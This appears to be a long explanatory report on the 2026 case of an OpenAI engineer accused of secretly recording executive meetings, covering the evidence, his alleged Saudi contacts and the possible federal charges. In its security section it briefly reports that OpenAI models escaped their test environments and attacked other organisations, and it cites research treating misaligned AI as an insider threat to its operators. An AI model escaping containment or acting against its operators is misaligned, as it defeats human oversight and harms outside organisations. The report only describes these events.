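People cannot pass on a model's weights in conversation. At 150 words a minute, 160 hours of uninterrupted speech would produce about 1.4 million words, or roughly 9 megabytes of plain text. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up a terabyte, more than 100,000 times as much. OpenAI does not publish the sizes of its latest models, but even a model a hundredth of that size would be over 1,000 times larger than the transcript.

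A few sentences about a training method could still be worth a lot of money, though mostly to a listener who already had researchers, data and a great deal of computing power. The likely beneficiaries are therefore rival AI companies and well-funded governments, whereas a much wider range of people could use stolen weights. The theft of a spoken idea is also harder to detect. Moving a terabyte of weights out of a company's network can set off alarms, but someone who has heard an idea can use it without OpenAI ever knowing.

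Recordings could also help someone steal model weights later, if people in the meetings discussed who had access to the weights or which security problems remained. Prosecutors have not publicly alleged a plan to do this.

Early research on security at AI companies focused particularly on model weights. RAND, a US research organisation, described 38 ways of attacking them in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). A security expert quoted in ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* said hackers also want other information, including research know-how, sources of training data, and details about an AI company's clients. Much of this could come up in a meeting.

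The hacker in that 2023 breach also got employees' discussions rather than a model. Unnamed company sources told the *New York Times* that the hacker had reached only an employee forum, according to The Blaze. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, called the breach a "major security incident", while *TechCrunch* considered it minor compared with what the hacker could have reached, such as unfinished models and secret roadmaps. By that standard, recordings of executives might be more serious, because executives are likely to discuss roadmaps.

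### How well did OpenAI guard against insiders?

Dataconomy (2025), drawing on a *Financial Times* report, says OpenAI already had a policy called "information tenting", which restricted employees' access to sensitive algorithms and new products. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space. The company tightened security further after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. OpenAI claims that DeepSeek improperly copied its models by training on their outputs.

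Tenting can stop employees from overhearing each other, but it does little against a hidden recorder. It may make a closed meeting room a better place to hide one, since people who cannot talk at their desks will talk there.

Employees began raising concerns about OpenAI's security with its leaders and board before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, five people familiar with the matter told Reuters (AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). The sources said OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see details of projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search through it. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not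 contain model weights.

If the sources are right, an engineer with access to that code could have learned much about OpenAI's research without hiding a microphone. Someone interested in customers, priorities or dealings with governments would have had more reason to record executives. It is unclear how much of the code Alfozan could see.

Security specialists call this kind of danger insider risk. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) quotes a US definition that covers people who use their "authorized access, wittingly or unwittingly" to harm the country's security. The allegations against Alfozan fit only part of that definition. He had permission to be in the office and use its AI assistant, but prosecutors say he had none to enter the executive conference room. A company that monitors only how employees use their permissions could therefore miss a recorder behind a television.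 Better locks or regular searches of the room would have been more likely to stop it.

That paper and *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) are both mainly about AI systems that might act against the organisations using them. *I'm Sorry Dave* applies lessons from personnel security to such systems, but cautions that organisations still find human insiders hard to manage. After the arrest, researchers argued that AI companies needed tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information, as DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*. However, OpenAI already had a limit on access to the executive conference room and apparently failed to enforce it.

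### What has OpenAI said and done?

In a public statement on 13 October, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had used its models "to understand the device and where it had come from", and had identified an employee who planted it a few days earlier. ABC News published the statement in an Associated Press story, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

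The statement does not specify which models OpenAI used or what information it gave them. A model could plausibly have recognised the circuit board in a photograph, analysed its firmware or searched office records for people who had been near the room. But a model's conclusion would not prove who planted the device, and the publicly described case against Alfozan relies on other evidence, such as the camera footage and the second recorder in his bag. OpenAI also sells access to its models, so it had a commercial reason to credit them.

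OpenAI added that it had "no indications" at that time that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Six weeks later, prosecutors described the files on his laptop. Their description does not directly contradict OpenAI's statement, which did not mention recorded conversations or deal documents. "Customer data" usually means information that customers put into a company's products, so it might not include a recording of a meeting about a customer, though the customer might see little difference.

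The company also said it had evidence that Alfozan planned to put listening devices elsewhere in the office, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026). It did not describe that evidence publicly, but it may have meant the chatbot requests about a second and third recorder.

The clearest security change after the discovery was the new camera in the executive conference room. A larger effort had begun in August 2026, when Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. That was before the first dated folder of recordings, so it was not a response to them. Work on computer systems would also have done little to stop someone from hiding a microphone.

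OpenAI was under pressure over a different security problem when its staff found the television device. The day before, the *New York Times* had reported that executives ignored two employees' warnings about weak security around the company's AI models, which later escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. The Straits Times republished the story as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The warnings were about containing AI rather than catching spies, but Reuters heard a similar complaint, that executives put speed ahead of security. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, has written that leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

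Elana Widmann, an OpenAI spokesperson, told Reuters that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and foreign states. She said its recent actions "show that programme doing its job". Staff found the television device about two days after its estimated installation, which supports her claim. But Widmann spoke before the November filings. If the prosecutors' dates are right, somebody had been recording meetings for about three weeks before OpenAI noticed.

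At the start of October, OpenAI also parted ways with three researchers who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. No public evidence connects them to Alfozan.

OpenAI does not appear to have responded publicly to the November filings or announced new security measures in response. It is also unclear whether the company has told the customers and foreign officials that someone may have recorded their meetings. It could have done so privately, since confidentiality agreements between companies often require one side to tell the other about a leak. US laws that require companies to announce data breaches mostly cover personal details such as Social Security numbers, so they might not apply to recordings of business meetings.

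### Did officials' language match the charge?

In October, officials described the case as a matter of national security, but the interception charge does not require a connection to national security or a foreign government. Prosecutors could bring it against someone who hid a microphone in a rival restaurant's office.

Of the three officials quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice press release, FBI Director Kash Patel addressed the charge most directly. He said that Alfozan had allegedly hidden the device "to secretly capture sensitive communications about the company's super intelligence technology". "Super intelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people. Patel's phrase is narrower and more dramatic than the complaint, which says people also discussed ordinary business in the room. He added that protecting such technology was among the FBI's "highest counterintelligence priorities".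 Counterintelligence is work against foreign spies, though Patel did not directly call Alfozan one.

Jay Clayton, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, linked the arrest to "winning the global super intelligence race" and praised President Trump for creating the Super Intelligence Force. Craig Missakian, the US Attorney, called protecting American innovation "a matter of national security".

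Missakian's remark about stealing technology fits the charge least well, because he added "as alleged in the complaint", and the complaint does not allege theft. Secretly recording a company's confidential plans might count as stealing them in everyday speech, but a prosecutor announcing a criminal charge has more reason to distinguish recording from theft.

The officials may have known more than they could say, since prosecutors were writing about Saudi officials within a week. The FBI also had little time because Alfozan was about to fly to Saudi Arabia, so it may have chosen a charge it could support quickly. In *Saudi national arrested over alleged planting of recording device at OpenAI*, Goswami (2026) took the FBI's speed and the public announcement as signs of how much was at stake for the government and the leading AI companies.

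Six weeks later, Tse said there was no spy story, then added that "the government doesn't have that", according to The Jerusalem Post.

### Has anyone been harmed?

The harm described so far is only potential. There are no public reports of a customer leaving OpenAI over the recordings, a rival using information from them, or anyone exploiting a safety problem discussed in them. Prosecutors have not publicly alleged that anyone else received the files, and as of October they had not said what Alfozan might have wanted to do with them.

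The lack of reports is only weak evidence that nothing happened. If a rival offered a customer a lower price, OpenAI would have trouble telling whether the rival had heard a recording or just guessed well. Research ideas could take months to appear in another company's product, and that company might have come up with them independently.

The people in the meetings may have been wronged even if nobody else ever hears the files. The federal Wiretap Act lets someone whose conversation was illegally intercepted sue the person responsible, and a court can award $10,000 or more without proof of financial loss. OpenAI's visitors and executives could both sue if they can show who recorded them and that the recording was illegal.

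## What contacts with Saudi officials do prosecutors allege?

Prosecutors allege that Alfozan exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who was trying to recruit him, and with representatives of the kingdom's communications ministry. They reportedly also allege that he was in contact with the communications minister and that he sought details of OpenAI's meetings with Saudi officials, but much less is known about those two claims.

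The royal's messages are the best documented because prosecutors quoted from them in their 18 October detention memo. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reproduces the main passage.

In their motion of 25 November, prosecutors cited Alfozan's "extensive communications with government officials", in KQED's paraphrase, as a reason he might flee. Talking to foreign officials is legal, and prosecutors did not need to show that these conversations were improper to make that argument. A job offer in Riyadh would give him somewhere to go even if it was innocent. The contacts, as described, do not show why anyone recorded OpenAI's meetings.

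The only contacts reporters have described in any detail are messages, a job offer, an interview and a part-time role at an investment firm. RAED Ventures listed him as a partner when the case became public in October, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *FBI Arrests Saudi OpenAI Employee For Planting Recording Device In Conference Room* (2026). Moon's headline calls him "allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government", which could give the impression that he worked for it.

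| Contact | Date | Form | Subject | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the royal family | 2025 and 2026, most recently 5 October 2026 | WhatsApp | A Saudi AI initiative, and when he would leave OpenAI | ABC News |
| Communications ministry representatives | Unclear | WhatsApp | Unclear | Focal News |
| Misk Foundation | 9 October 2026 | Interview | A place on a leadership programme | 凤凰网 |
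| RAED Ventures | Listed in October 2026 | Venture partner | Investment in start-ups | Bot Mutiny, Slashdot |

### The royal's job offer

Prosecutors wrote that Alfozan was in "frequent communication" with the royal throughout 2025 and 2026. The royal told him about a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia and wanted him to join it. In May 2026 the royal wrote, "Saudi needs you more then [sic] the US!", and Alfozan answered "100".

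Prosecutors took the answer to mean that he agreed. They are probably right, since "100" is common slang for complete agreement. But it is also an easy reply to a flattering message from someone important, and it doesn't commit him to anything. He was still working at OpenAI five months later.

The royal repeatedly asked Alfozan when he planned to leave, and Alfozan said he would wait until his stock had vested. According to 凤凰网's summary of a CNBC report, he received $2.2 million in OpenAI equity when he joined, along with a starting salary of $325,000 that was later raised to $385,000. The equity was worth nearly six times his higher annual salary. Many engineers would give a recruiter the same answer, whether they meant to accept eventually or were politely putting the recruiter off.

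In making the offer, the royal was asking Alfozan to leave OpenAI, which fits poorly with the idea that the royal was running a spy there. Someone who wanted a steady supply of the company's secrets would want Alfozan to stay, because he would lose his access the day he left.

However, if Alfozan expected to leave OpenAI, he could have decided on his own to collect information about its plans, thinking it would make him more valuable to an employer in Riyadh. 凤凰网 notes that prosecutors did not accuse the royal of telling him to plant a recorder or take information from OpenAI.

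If "throughout 2025" is accurate, the two were already in touch before he started at OpenAI in July, so the royal did not seek him out only because he worked there. The new job may still have increased the royal's interest in him. Prosecutors are not reported to have alleged that the royal encouraged him to apply to OpenAI.

The most recent message prosecutors mentioned was from 5 October 2026, the same day a camera filmed Alfozan looking behind the television, OpenAI's security staff searched his bag, and he allegedly photographed a confidential document. The timing would matter if he told the royal about any of this or sent the photographs, but it could be a coincidence if the two wrote to each other often. The messages quoted in news reports are about recruitment.

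It is also unclear whether the royal holds a government post. Focal News refers to a "royal family official", but the phrase ABC News quotes from the memo is "a member of the Saudi Royal Family". Many of the family's thousands of members have no official role. An approach from a minister's office would be much closer to an approach from the state than one from a prince with a private business. The description of an AI initiative "being launched in Saudi Arabia" does not settle the question, because the initiative could be a government programme, a company or a charity.

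Investigators also found a note called "Riyadh tasks", last edited on 13 September. It included finding an apartment, finding a job for his wife and getting a Saudi passport for their son. The note suggests that the family was seriously considering a move, so the royal may have been encouraging an existing plan. The tasks ABC News lists are ordinary for a family moving abroad, and none concerns OpenAI.

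### Why does Saudi Arabia recruit AI engineers?

AI is part of the Saudi government's plan to make its economy less dependent on oil. The kingdom has money, land and cheap energy for data centres, but few engineers with experience at the leading AI companies. In May 2025 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain, a state-owned company that builds data centres and develops AI models.

Alfozan would have been an obvious person to recruit even if he knew no secrets, because he was a Saudi citizen with family in the kingdom who had worked at Meta and OpenAI. He had also publicly encouraged people to take skills home. Foreign engineers with similar experience would need a visa and a reason to move to Riyadh.

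Saudi Arabia also wants American technology companies to invest and build there. During a visit to Silicon Valley in September 2026, its communications minister discussed AI, computing capacity and ways to help Saudi start-ups expand abroad, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Communications Minister Discusses Strengthening Saudi Arabia’s AI Partnerships in Silicon Valley* (2026). Al-Kinani's *Saudi Arabia steps up Silicon Valley push to build AI ecosystem* (2026) reported that he met leaders from OpenAI, the computer maker Dell and venture capital firms, among others. He also aimed to connect Saudi start-ups with foreign expertise.

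The minister had already met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in the United States in October 2025. They discussed "enabling AI inference centers globally", according to the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Minister of Communications Meets with OpenAI CEO to Strengthen Partnerships in AI* (2025). Inference centres are data centres that run trained AI models for users. The ministry linked the talks to its hope of making the kingdom a global hub for research and technology, but did not announce an agreement.

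These public meetings support two different interpretations of Alfozan's contacts. The ministry could deal with OpenAI openly at the highest level, so it did not need an engineer to introduce it. But as a possible business partner, it also had an interest in what OpenAI would pay for computing power and which other countries the company was considering. Companies try to keep such information from the other side in a negotiation, and OpenAI's executives might discuss it in a closed meeting room.

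### The ministry and the minister

Focal News, citing court records, reports that Alfozan communicated over WhatsApp with representatives of the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology. It does not name them or describe the messages. "Representatives" could mean anyone from a senior adviser to an employee organising an event.

He had ordinary reasons to know people there. His non-profit connected Silicon Valley talent with Saudi companies, and the ministry was trying to do much the same. He was also a partner at a Saudi firm that invested in start-ups. If the messages were about conference speakers or engineers looking for work in Riyadh, they would be weak evidence about the recordings.

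Messages about OpenAI would be harder to explain. An employee who discusses his company with a potential business partner may break company rules even if he reveals nothing secret, particularly if he has not told his managers about the relationship. It is unclear whether OpenAI knew that Alfozan was in contact with the ministry. The company might have welcomed the connection if he had disclosed it, since its leaders were meeting the minister.

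The alleged contact with the minister is less well documented than the messages with the ministry's representatives, and its date, channel and content are unclear. "Contact" could mean a private exchange about OpenAI or a handshake at a reception for Saudis in California, and the private exchange would be much more significant. Ministers who visit Silicon Valley to attract talent usually want to meet engineers from their own country, and Alfozan ran an organisation devoted to that purpose.

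Prosecutors could show which of these possibilities is right by quoting the messages, as they did with the royal's. The dates would also help, because messages from before July 2025 could not have been about his work at OpenAI, though a burst of messages around the minister's visit in September 2026 might have been about the visit, the company or both.

### Did he ask about OpenAI's meetings with Saudi officials?

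His alleged questions about OpenAI's Saudi meetings could be more damaging than the job offer, because they concern the company's business and not just his own career. It is unclear whom he asked, when, and whether prosecutors believe he passed the answers to anyone.

A Saudi employee might reasonably be curious about his employer's plans in his home country. Alfozan may have hoped to work on a Saudi project, which would have let him return home without giving up his OpenAI stock. He might also have wanted to know whether the company's plans would create opportunities for his non-profit or the start-ups he advised. That motive would raise a conflict of interest, but it would not require the Saudi government's involvement.

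If he had no part in the meeting, asking a colleague beforehand for its time and room would look more like preparation to record it than asking afterward how it had gone, which is ordinary office conversation. His alleged questions to OpenAI's internal assistant about where external partners met cover a period that includes the minister's visit, but no public evidence shows that he was asking about Saudi visitors.

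The visit also overlaps with the recordings. Asharq Al-Awsat published its account of the first day early on 9 September, when it was still the evening of 8 September in California. The first folder on Alfozan's laptop is dated 8 September. Al-Kinani's article of 10 September mentions the discussions with OpenAI, so they probably took place in the first two days covered by the folders.

The foreign government in the recorded meeting may therefore have been Saudi Arabia. But the minister could have met OpenAI's leaders somewhere else, and a company of OpenAI's size receives officials from many countries. 8 September was the first working day after a holiday weekend, which could also explain the starting date.

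Another meeting could fit the prosecutors' description equally well. According to 凤凰网, prosecutors wrote in October that OpenAI executives had met government officials in the executive conference room in the days around when the television device was installed. The estimated installation date is 28 September, almost three weeks after the minister's visit began. Those officials may have been American, and it is unclear whether any of the recordings captured them.

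If the recorded visitors were Saudi, their government would already know what they had said and heard. A recording would be most useful to it for what OpenAI's staff said before the visitors arrived or after they left, which might include the lowest price they would accept or how much they trusted the other side. Even so, a recording of Saudi visitors would not show that anyone in Saudi Arabia had asked for or received it.

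### Misk and RAED Ventures

On the day of his arrest, Alfozan had an interview for the Misk Foundation's "2030 Leaders" programme, according to 凤凰网. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman founded Misk, a non-profit that supports young Saudis, in 2011. Alfozan would have had to take part in the programme in Riyadh.

The timing of the arrest means little, because the FBI chose the date and had to act before his flight on 12 October. A place on Misk's leadership programme could have introduced him to influential people, and Misk's connection to the crown prince makes it closer to the government than an ordinary charity. But ambitious Saudis have an obvious reason to apply for such a programme. He had also taken part in Mawhiba, the scheme for gifted pupils, long before he worked for any AI company.

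The interview is better evidence that he wanted a future in Saudi Arabia than that he was spying for it. It fits the royal's job offer and the "Riyadh tasks" note. If he already had a secret and valuable relationship with the Saudi state, he might not have needed an interview to get noticed, although he could still have wanted the public recognition.

His role at RAED Ventures was also public. The firm focuses on the Middle East and North Africa, according to CNBC, as quoted by Slashdot. Venture partners usually work part-time, finding promising start-ups or advising on investments, and do not necessarily own part of the firm.

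RAED also lists a Saudi prince as a partner, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of a CNBC report. The prince is not reported to be accused of anything, and no public evidence identifies him as the royal who sent the WhatsApp messages. The royal family has thousands of members, so the sender could be someone else. Alfozan was one of about 20 venture partners, so he and the prince may hardly have known each other.

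Alfozan's role at RAED suggests a possible commercial motive for the recordings. An investor who knew what OpenAI planned to release could avoid start-ups about to face competition from it, and one who knew what OpenAI's customers wanted could look for companies that offered it. Prosecutors are not reported to have alleged that Alfozan used information in this way or that RAED received any. If they could show that he wanted to profit from the recordings, his Saudi connections would not necessarily suggest that the Saudi government was involved.

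### What have the defence and Saudi Arabia said?

Alfozan's lawyers have publicly said more about the case for detaining him than about the individual messages. In October his lawyer William Pernik wrote that a person's nationality does not prove that he intends to flee, and that the planned trip to Saudi Arabia was for family and immigration reasons, according to 凤凰网. Pernik's firm declined to comment to ABC News on the detention memo. David Rizk, who filed the November motion for Alfozan's release, called the idea that Alfozan was an unregistered Saudi agent "speculation".

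Rizk's motion disputes a conclusion prosecutors might draw from the contacts but does not necessarily deny that the contacts took place. The defence could accept the royal's messages as genuine and argue that they show a Saudi engineer considering a job at home. That would explain the quoted messages fairly well, but it would be a weaker explanation for his questions about OpenAI's private meetings, unless he had a work-related reason to ask them.

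The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay the accused engineer's bond, and prosecutors say a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for his wife and son, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). The Saudi embassy in Washington had not answered CNBC's requests for comment by 19 October, 凤凰网 reported. Its silence is not an admission, since governments often refuse to discuss criminal cases against their citizens.

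## Does the evidence show spying for Saudi Arabia?

The evidence made public by early December 2026 does not show that Alfozan spied for Saudi Arabia. If the allegations hold up, prosecutors have a strong case that he secretly recorded OpenAI's meetings, and they may be able to build one that he stole trade secrets. They have much less evidence that he did either for the Saudi government. No published message or document connects the recordings with anyone in Saudi Arabia.

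US law has no crime called spying. The Espionage Act mostly protects information about national defence, which would not usually include a private company's product plans. Someone who takes a company's secrets for a foreign government is more likely to be charged with economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit that government, or with acting as a foreign agent without notifying the US authorities. Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with either crime.

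### Which charges does he face now?

He appears to be charged only with interception. At the hearing on 24 November, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse described the government's case as limited to intercepting oral communications, according to an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). On 3 December, KQED still described him as accused only of secretly recording conversations.

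Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027, according to Bot Mutiny. Since a trial date is set, a grand jury has presumably indicted the defendant, unless he gave up his right to an indictment.

Prosecutors can still ask a grand jury to add charges. They generally have five years from the date of a federal crime to bring a case, so they would have until September 2031 for conduct in September 2026. A conviction or acquittal on the interception charge would not necessarily prevent a later trade-secret case, because the law requires prosecutors to prove different facts for each offence.

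### What would prosecutors have to prove?

To convict Alfozan of interception under 18 U.S.C. § 2511, a jury would have to find that he intentionally used a device to intercept speech, or tried to. The speakers must have expected, justifiably given the circumstances, that nobody was intercepting their conversation. Prosecutors would also have to show a connection to interstate commerce, which gives the federal government authority over the crime. Recording at a business whose operations affect interstate commerce is enough, and OpenAI sells its products around the world.

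Prosecutors do not have to prove a motive. An engineer who bugs other people's meetings out of curiosity commits the same offence as one who does it for a foreign ministry, and both face a maximum of five years in prison. The defence's description of him as a curious tinkerer might therefore help him more at sentencing than at trial. Passing a recording to someone else can be a separate offence under the same section, also with a maximum of five years.

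Motive matters a great deal for theft of trade secrets under § 1832, which carries up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors would have to identify a trade secret and prove that he knowingly took or copied it without permission. They would also have to prove that he meant to use it for the economic benefit of someone other than OpenAI, and intended or knew that this would harm the company. The person who benefits can be the thief, so prosecutors could bring this charge without mentioning Saudi Arabia.

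An attempted theft carries the same maximum penalty and may be easier to prove. In *United States v. Hsu* (1998), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that prosecutors charging an attempt had to show that the defendant believed the information was a trade secret, but not that it was one. That ruling does not bind courts in San Francisco, but prosecutors there might use its reasoning to bring a case based on recordings that contain only "what may be trade secrets". Prosecutors would still need proof of what Alfozan planned to do with the recordings.

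Economic espionage under § 1831 is punishable by up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. It covers the same kinds of taking and copying, but the defendant must have intended or known that the offence would benefit a foreign government, an organisation it controls or one of its agents. The benefit does not have to be economic. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the foreign government asked for the secrets or received them.

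The case of Dongfan Chung, a Boeing engineer, illustrates this. His economic espionage counts concerned secret documents he kept at his home in California, and the appeals court that covers the state upheld his convictions in 2011. Keeping the documents intending to benefit China was enough to convict him. However, prosecutors proved that intention partly with years of correspondence in which Chinese officials sent him technical questions. Nobody has described similar letters in Alfozan's case.

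A charge of acting as a foreign agent, under § 951, requires that the defendant agreed to operate in the United States under the direction or control of a foreign government or official, and acted on that agreement without first notifying the attorney general. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. The work need not involve secrets and can be otherwise legal, but the law exempts people engaged in lawful commercial transactions.

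In 2021, a federal appeals court in Virginia held that a person must do more than act in parallel with a foreign government or share one of its goals to be its agent. The case involved Bijan Rafiekian, a businessman accused of working for Turkey. By that standard, Alfozan's reply of "100" to a Saudi royal who said the kingdom needed him would not be enough to make him a Saudi agent, even if the royal held a government post.

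The table sets the public allegations against the main elements of the four offences.

| Offence and maximum prison term | What prosecutors must prove | Alleged evidence | What is missing in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interception, 5 years | He used a device to record speech, or tried to | Television device, camera footage, second recorder in his bag, audio on his laptop | Direct proof of who hid the television device and which recorder made the audio |
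| Interception | The speakers reasonably expected privacy | Closed meetings in a room reserved for executives | Little |
| Interception | He was not in the conversation and no participant had agreed | Prosecutors say he missed many of the meetings and told nobody at OpenAI | A list of those meetings and who attended |
| Theft of trade secrets, 10 years | The material included a trade secret | Discussions of what "may be" trade secrets; a confidential partnership document | Any specific secret |
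| Theft of trade secrets | He knowingly took or copied it without permission | Recordings, transcripts, photographs | How he got the document |
| Theft of trade secrets | He meant to benefit someone else or himself, and knew OpenAI would suffer | Sorted files, a job offer, a role at an investment firm | Any plan to use or sell the material |
| Economic espionage, 15 years | He stole a trade secret, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government | Saudi contacts; questions about OpenAI's Saudi meetings | Anything connecting the files with those contacts |
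| Foreign agent, 10 years | He agreed to act under a foreign government's direction or control | Messages with a royal and with ministry representatives | An instruction, or an agreement to follow one |
| Foreign agent | He acted on that agreement in the United States without notifying the attorney general | Recordings made in San Francisco | Proof that he made them for a government |

The evidence also lacks proof that he delivered material to Saudi officials. None of the four offences strictly requires such proof, but it would help prosecutors with most of the gaps in the lower half of the table. It would show whom he meant to benefit, and messages about the delivery might show whether anyone had asked for it. The Dropbox uploads that Moon reported do not prove that Saudi officials received anything.

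### How do the recordings and the Saudi contacts fit together?

Prosecutors' case for spying would be strongest if a jury considered all the evidence together. By their account, an engineer in touch with Saudi officials asked about OpenAI's meetings with those officials and about where the company met outsiders. They say he also secretly recorded dozens of conversations, at least one of them with a foreign government, and sorted transcripts by date and content while preparing to move to Riyadh. It is easier to think of an innocent reason for a chat with a recruiter or a question about a meeting room than for all of these actions together.

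However, the Saudi evidence is weaker than its volume suggests, because a plan to move home would explain much of it. A Saudi engineer with such a plan would probably talk to recruiters in Saudi Arabia, apply to a leadership programme, know people at the technology ministry and book a flight. If a jury already accepts that he wanted to move, each of those facts adds little to the case that he was a spy.

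A wish to impress a future employer or make money from investments might explain the recordings, though a planned move would not. If prosecutors proved either motive, it could support a charge of stealing trade secrets. It would support a charge of economic espionage only if he also knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit, which could be the case if the future employer were state-owned.

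His alleged questions about OpenAI's meetings with Saudi officials are the best link between the recordings and the contacts. If he asked when such a meeting would take place, recorded it, and then wrote to someone at the ministry, that would be strong evidence of spying. The public accounts do not establish that this happened.

The Saudi government's help after his arrest is weaker evidence. A government might pay for a family's flights or offer to cover a bond to protect a spy, but it might also do so for a citizen in trouble abroad. The help came after the recordings, so it cannot show that anyone in Riyadh had asked for them.

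The prosecutors' wording reflects the difference in the evidence. According to Focal News, they wrote that the evidence "strongly suggests" he recorded meetings without permission, but they are not reported to have written anything as firm about whether he acted under Saudi direction.

Prosecutors respond to such gaps by saying they are still investigating. They also wrote that the defence's motion "blithely dismisses the seriousness" of the existing charge, according to Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026), which quotes CNBC. An unfinished investigation means the evidence may change, but it doesn't indicate whether the evidence will get stronger or weaker.

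### Did prosecutors admit that they had no evidence of spying?

Alfozan's lawyer David Rizk says they admitted only to finding "no new evidence" of trade-secret theft or of unregistered work for Saudi Arabia.

Rizk reported the admission in a motion he filed in the week of 16 November, before prosecutors described the audio files on 23 November. The admission must have come before the motion, on a date that neither side appears to have made public. It could have been a written statement, or a remark in a call between lawyers that Rizk later summarised.

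Bot Mutiny noted that CNBC did not say whether the two sides' statements conflict. They need not, because prosecutors may have made the admission before they had opened or understood the audio files. They had not publicly mentioned any recovered recordings in October, and searching a computer can take weeks. The admission could then have been accurate when they made it but out of date by 23 November.

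Prosecutors might instead have known about the recordings but regarded them only as evidence of interception, which would make both statements technically correct. That would still be an odd way to describe the evidence, because dozens of hidden recordings that may contain trade secrets surely give some support to the theory that he was stealing those secrets.

The later discovery is the simpler explanation. If prosecutors had already understood the recordings in October, they would have had good reason to disclose them then, because the files would have helped them argue that the case against him was strong. They might still have withheld the recordings for a while to protect the investigation.

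In the passages CNBC quotes from their response, prosecutors do not deny the admission. They dispute the conclusion Rizk drew from it, saying that the investigation is continuing. This suggests that they had said something close to what he reported, although they may have denied it elsewhere in the filing.

The recordings have therefore made Rizk's statement on trade secrets much less useful to him, if not obsolete. His point about foreign agency has held up better, because the reported contents of the laptop do not include an instruction from a Saudi official or a promise to follow one. But even if prosecutors admitted that they had found nothing new, that admission would not cover the royal's messages, which they had already described in October.

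### What did the judge mean by "no spy story"?

Tse made the remark on 24 November, while explaining why he would let Alfozan out of jail. He was talking about the case "right now" and added that "the government doesn't have that", according to The Jerusalem Post.

The judge was most likely keeping to the charge in front of him. Deccan Chronicle reports that he said the government's case, limited to interception, did not justify keeping Alfozan in jail. Officials had been talking about national security since October, but prosecutors had not charged Alfozan with spying, and the judge declined to treat him as an accused spy.

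The added words can also mean that prosecutors lacked the evidence. The Jerusalem Post takes them that way, reporting that prosecutors had not shown enough proof that Alfozan was spying on OpenAI. That goes somewhat beyond Tse's words. Nobody had asked Tse to decide whether Alfozan was a spy, and prosecutors did not need to prove it to keep Alfozan in jail.

A pretrial release hearing cannot settle whether a defendant is guilty. The law governing these hearings expressly preserves the presumption of innocence. In *United States v. Motamedi* (1985), the federal appeals court for California held that the weight of the evidence is the least important factor in deciding release, partly because judges should not punish people for unproven crimes.

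Tse's remark does not clear Alfozan of spying. The trial jury does not have to follow it and would not normally hear about it, and a grand jury could still add charges. Tse is a magistrate judge and will not preside over the trial. Deccan Chronicle mistakenly calls him a district judge, which could make the remark seem weightier than it was.

The remark is still evidence about the state of the case in late November. Prosecutors had just sent him a filing about the recordings and Alfozan's links to Saudi Arabia, and they badly wanted to persuade him. If he had seen clear evidence that a foreign government was behind the bugging, he probably would not have spoken as he did. But he had only about a day to study the filing, and by saying "right now" he allowed that the case might change.

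### How does the proof compare with earlier cases?

Juries in the same federal district have convicted a Twitter employee of acting as a Saudi agent and a Google engineer of economic espionage. In both trials, prosecutors had evidence of the defendant's purpose that is missing from the public case against Alfozan.

#### Ahmad Abouammo and Twitter

Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's partnerships with media organisations and public figures in the Middle East. In August 2022 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of acting as a Saudi agent, conspiracy, wire fraud, money laundering and falsifying records. It acquitted him on several other fraud counts. That December a judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison.

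Prosecutors showed that Abouammo met Bader al-Asaker, an aide to Mohammed bin Salman, in London in December 2014 and received a luxury watch, which he later tried to sell for $42,000. Soon after the meeting, he began looking up the private details of Twitter users who had criticised the Saudi government, including an email address and a phone number. Asaker also sent $200,000 to a bank account in Lebanon that Abouammo controlled through a relative.

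The jury could therefore follow the relationship from a meeting with an official to a gift, to searches that served the official's interests, to more money. It could conclude without a written contract that Abouammo was working under Saudi direction. In Alfozan's case, prosecutors have described contacts with officials and a collection of secret recordings, but they have not reported any payment from an official before his arrest or any act that clearly followed a request. They also mentioned two Saudi bank accounts. Many Saudis living abroad keep accounts at home, but these might matter if they contained unexplained deposits.

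The cases share a link to the Misk Foundation. Asaker held a senior post there, and Alfozan had an interview for one of its programmes on the day of his arrest. The interview is very weak evidence that Alfozan was spying, because Misk deals with many young Saudis who have nothing to do with spying.

Abouammo's co-defendant, Ali Alzabarah, was a Saudi engineer at Twitter, so his job was more like Alfozan's. Prosecutors say he looked up the data of more than 6,000 users after meeting Asaker. He left for Saudi Arabia in December 2015, soon after Twitter confronted him, and has not stood trial in the United States.

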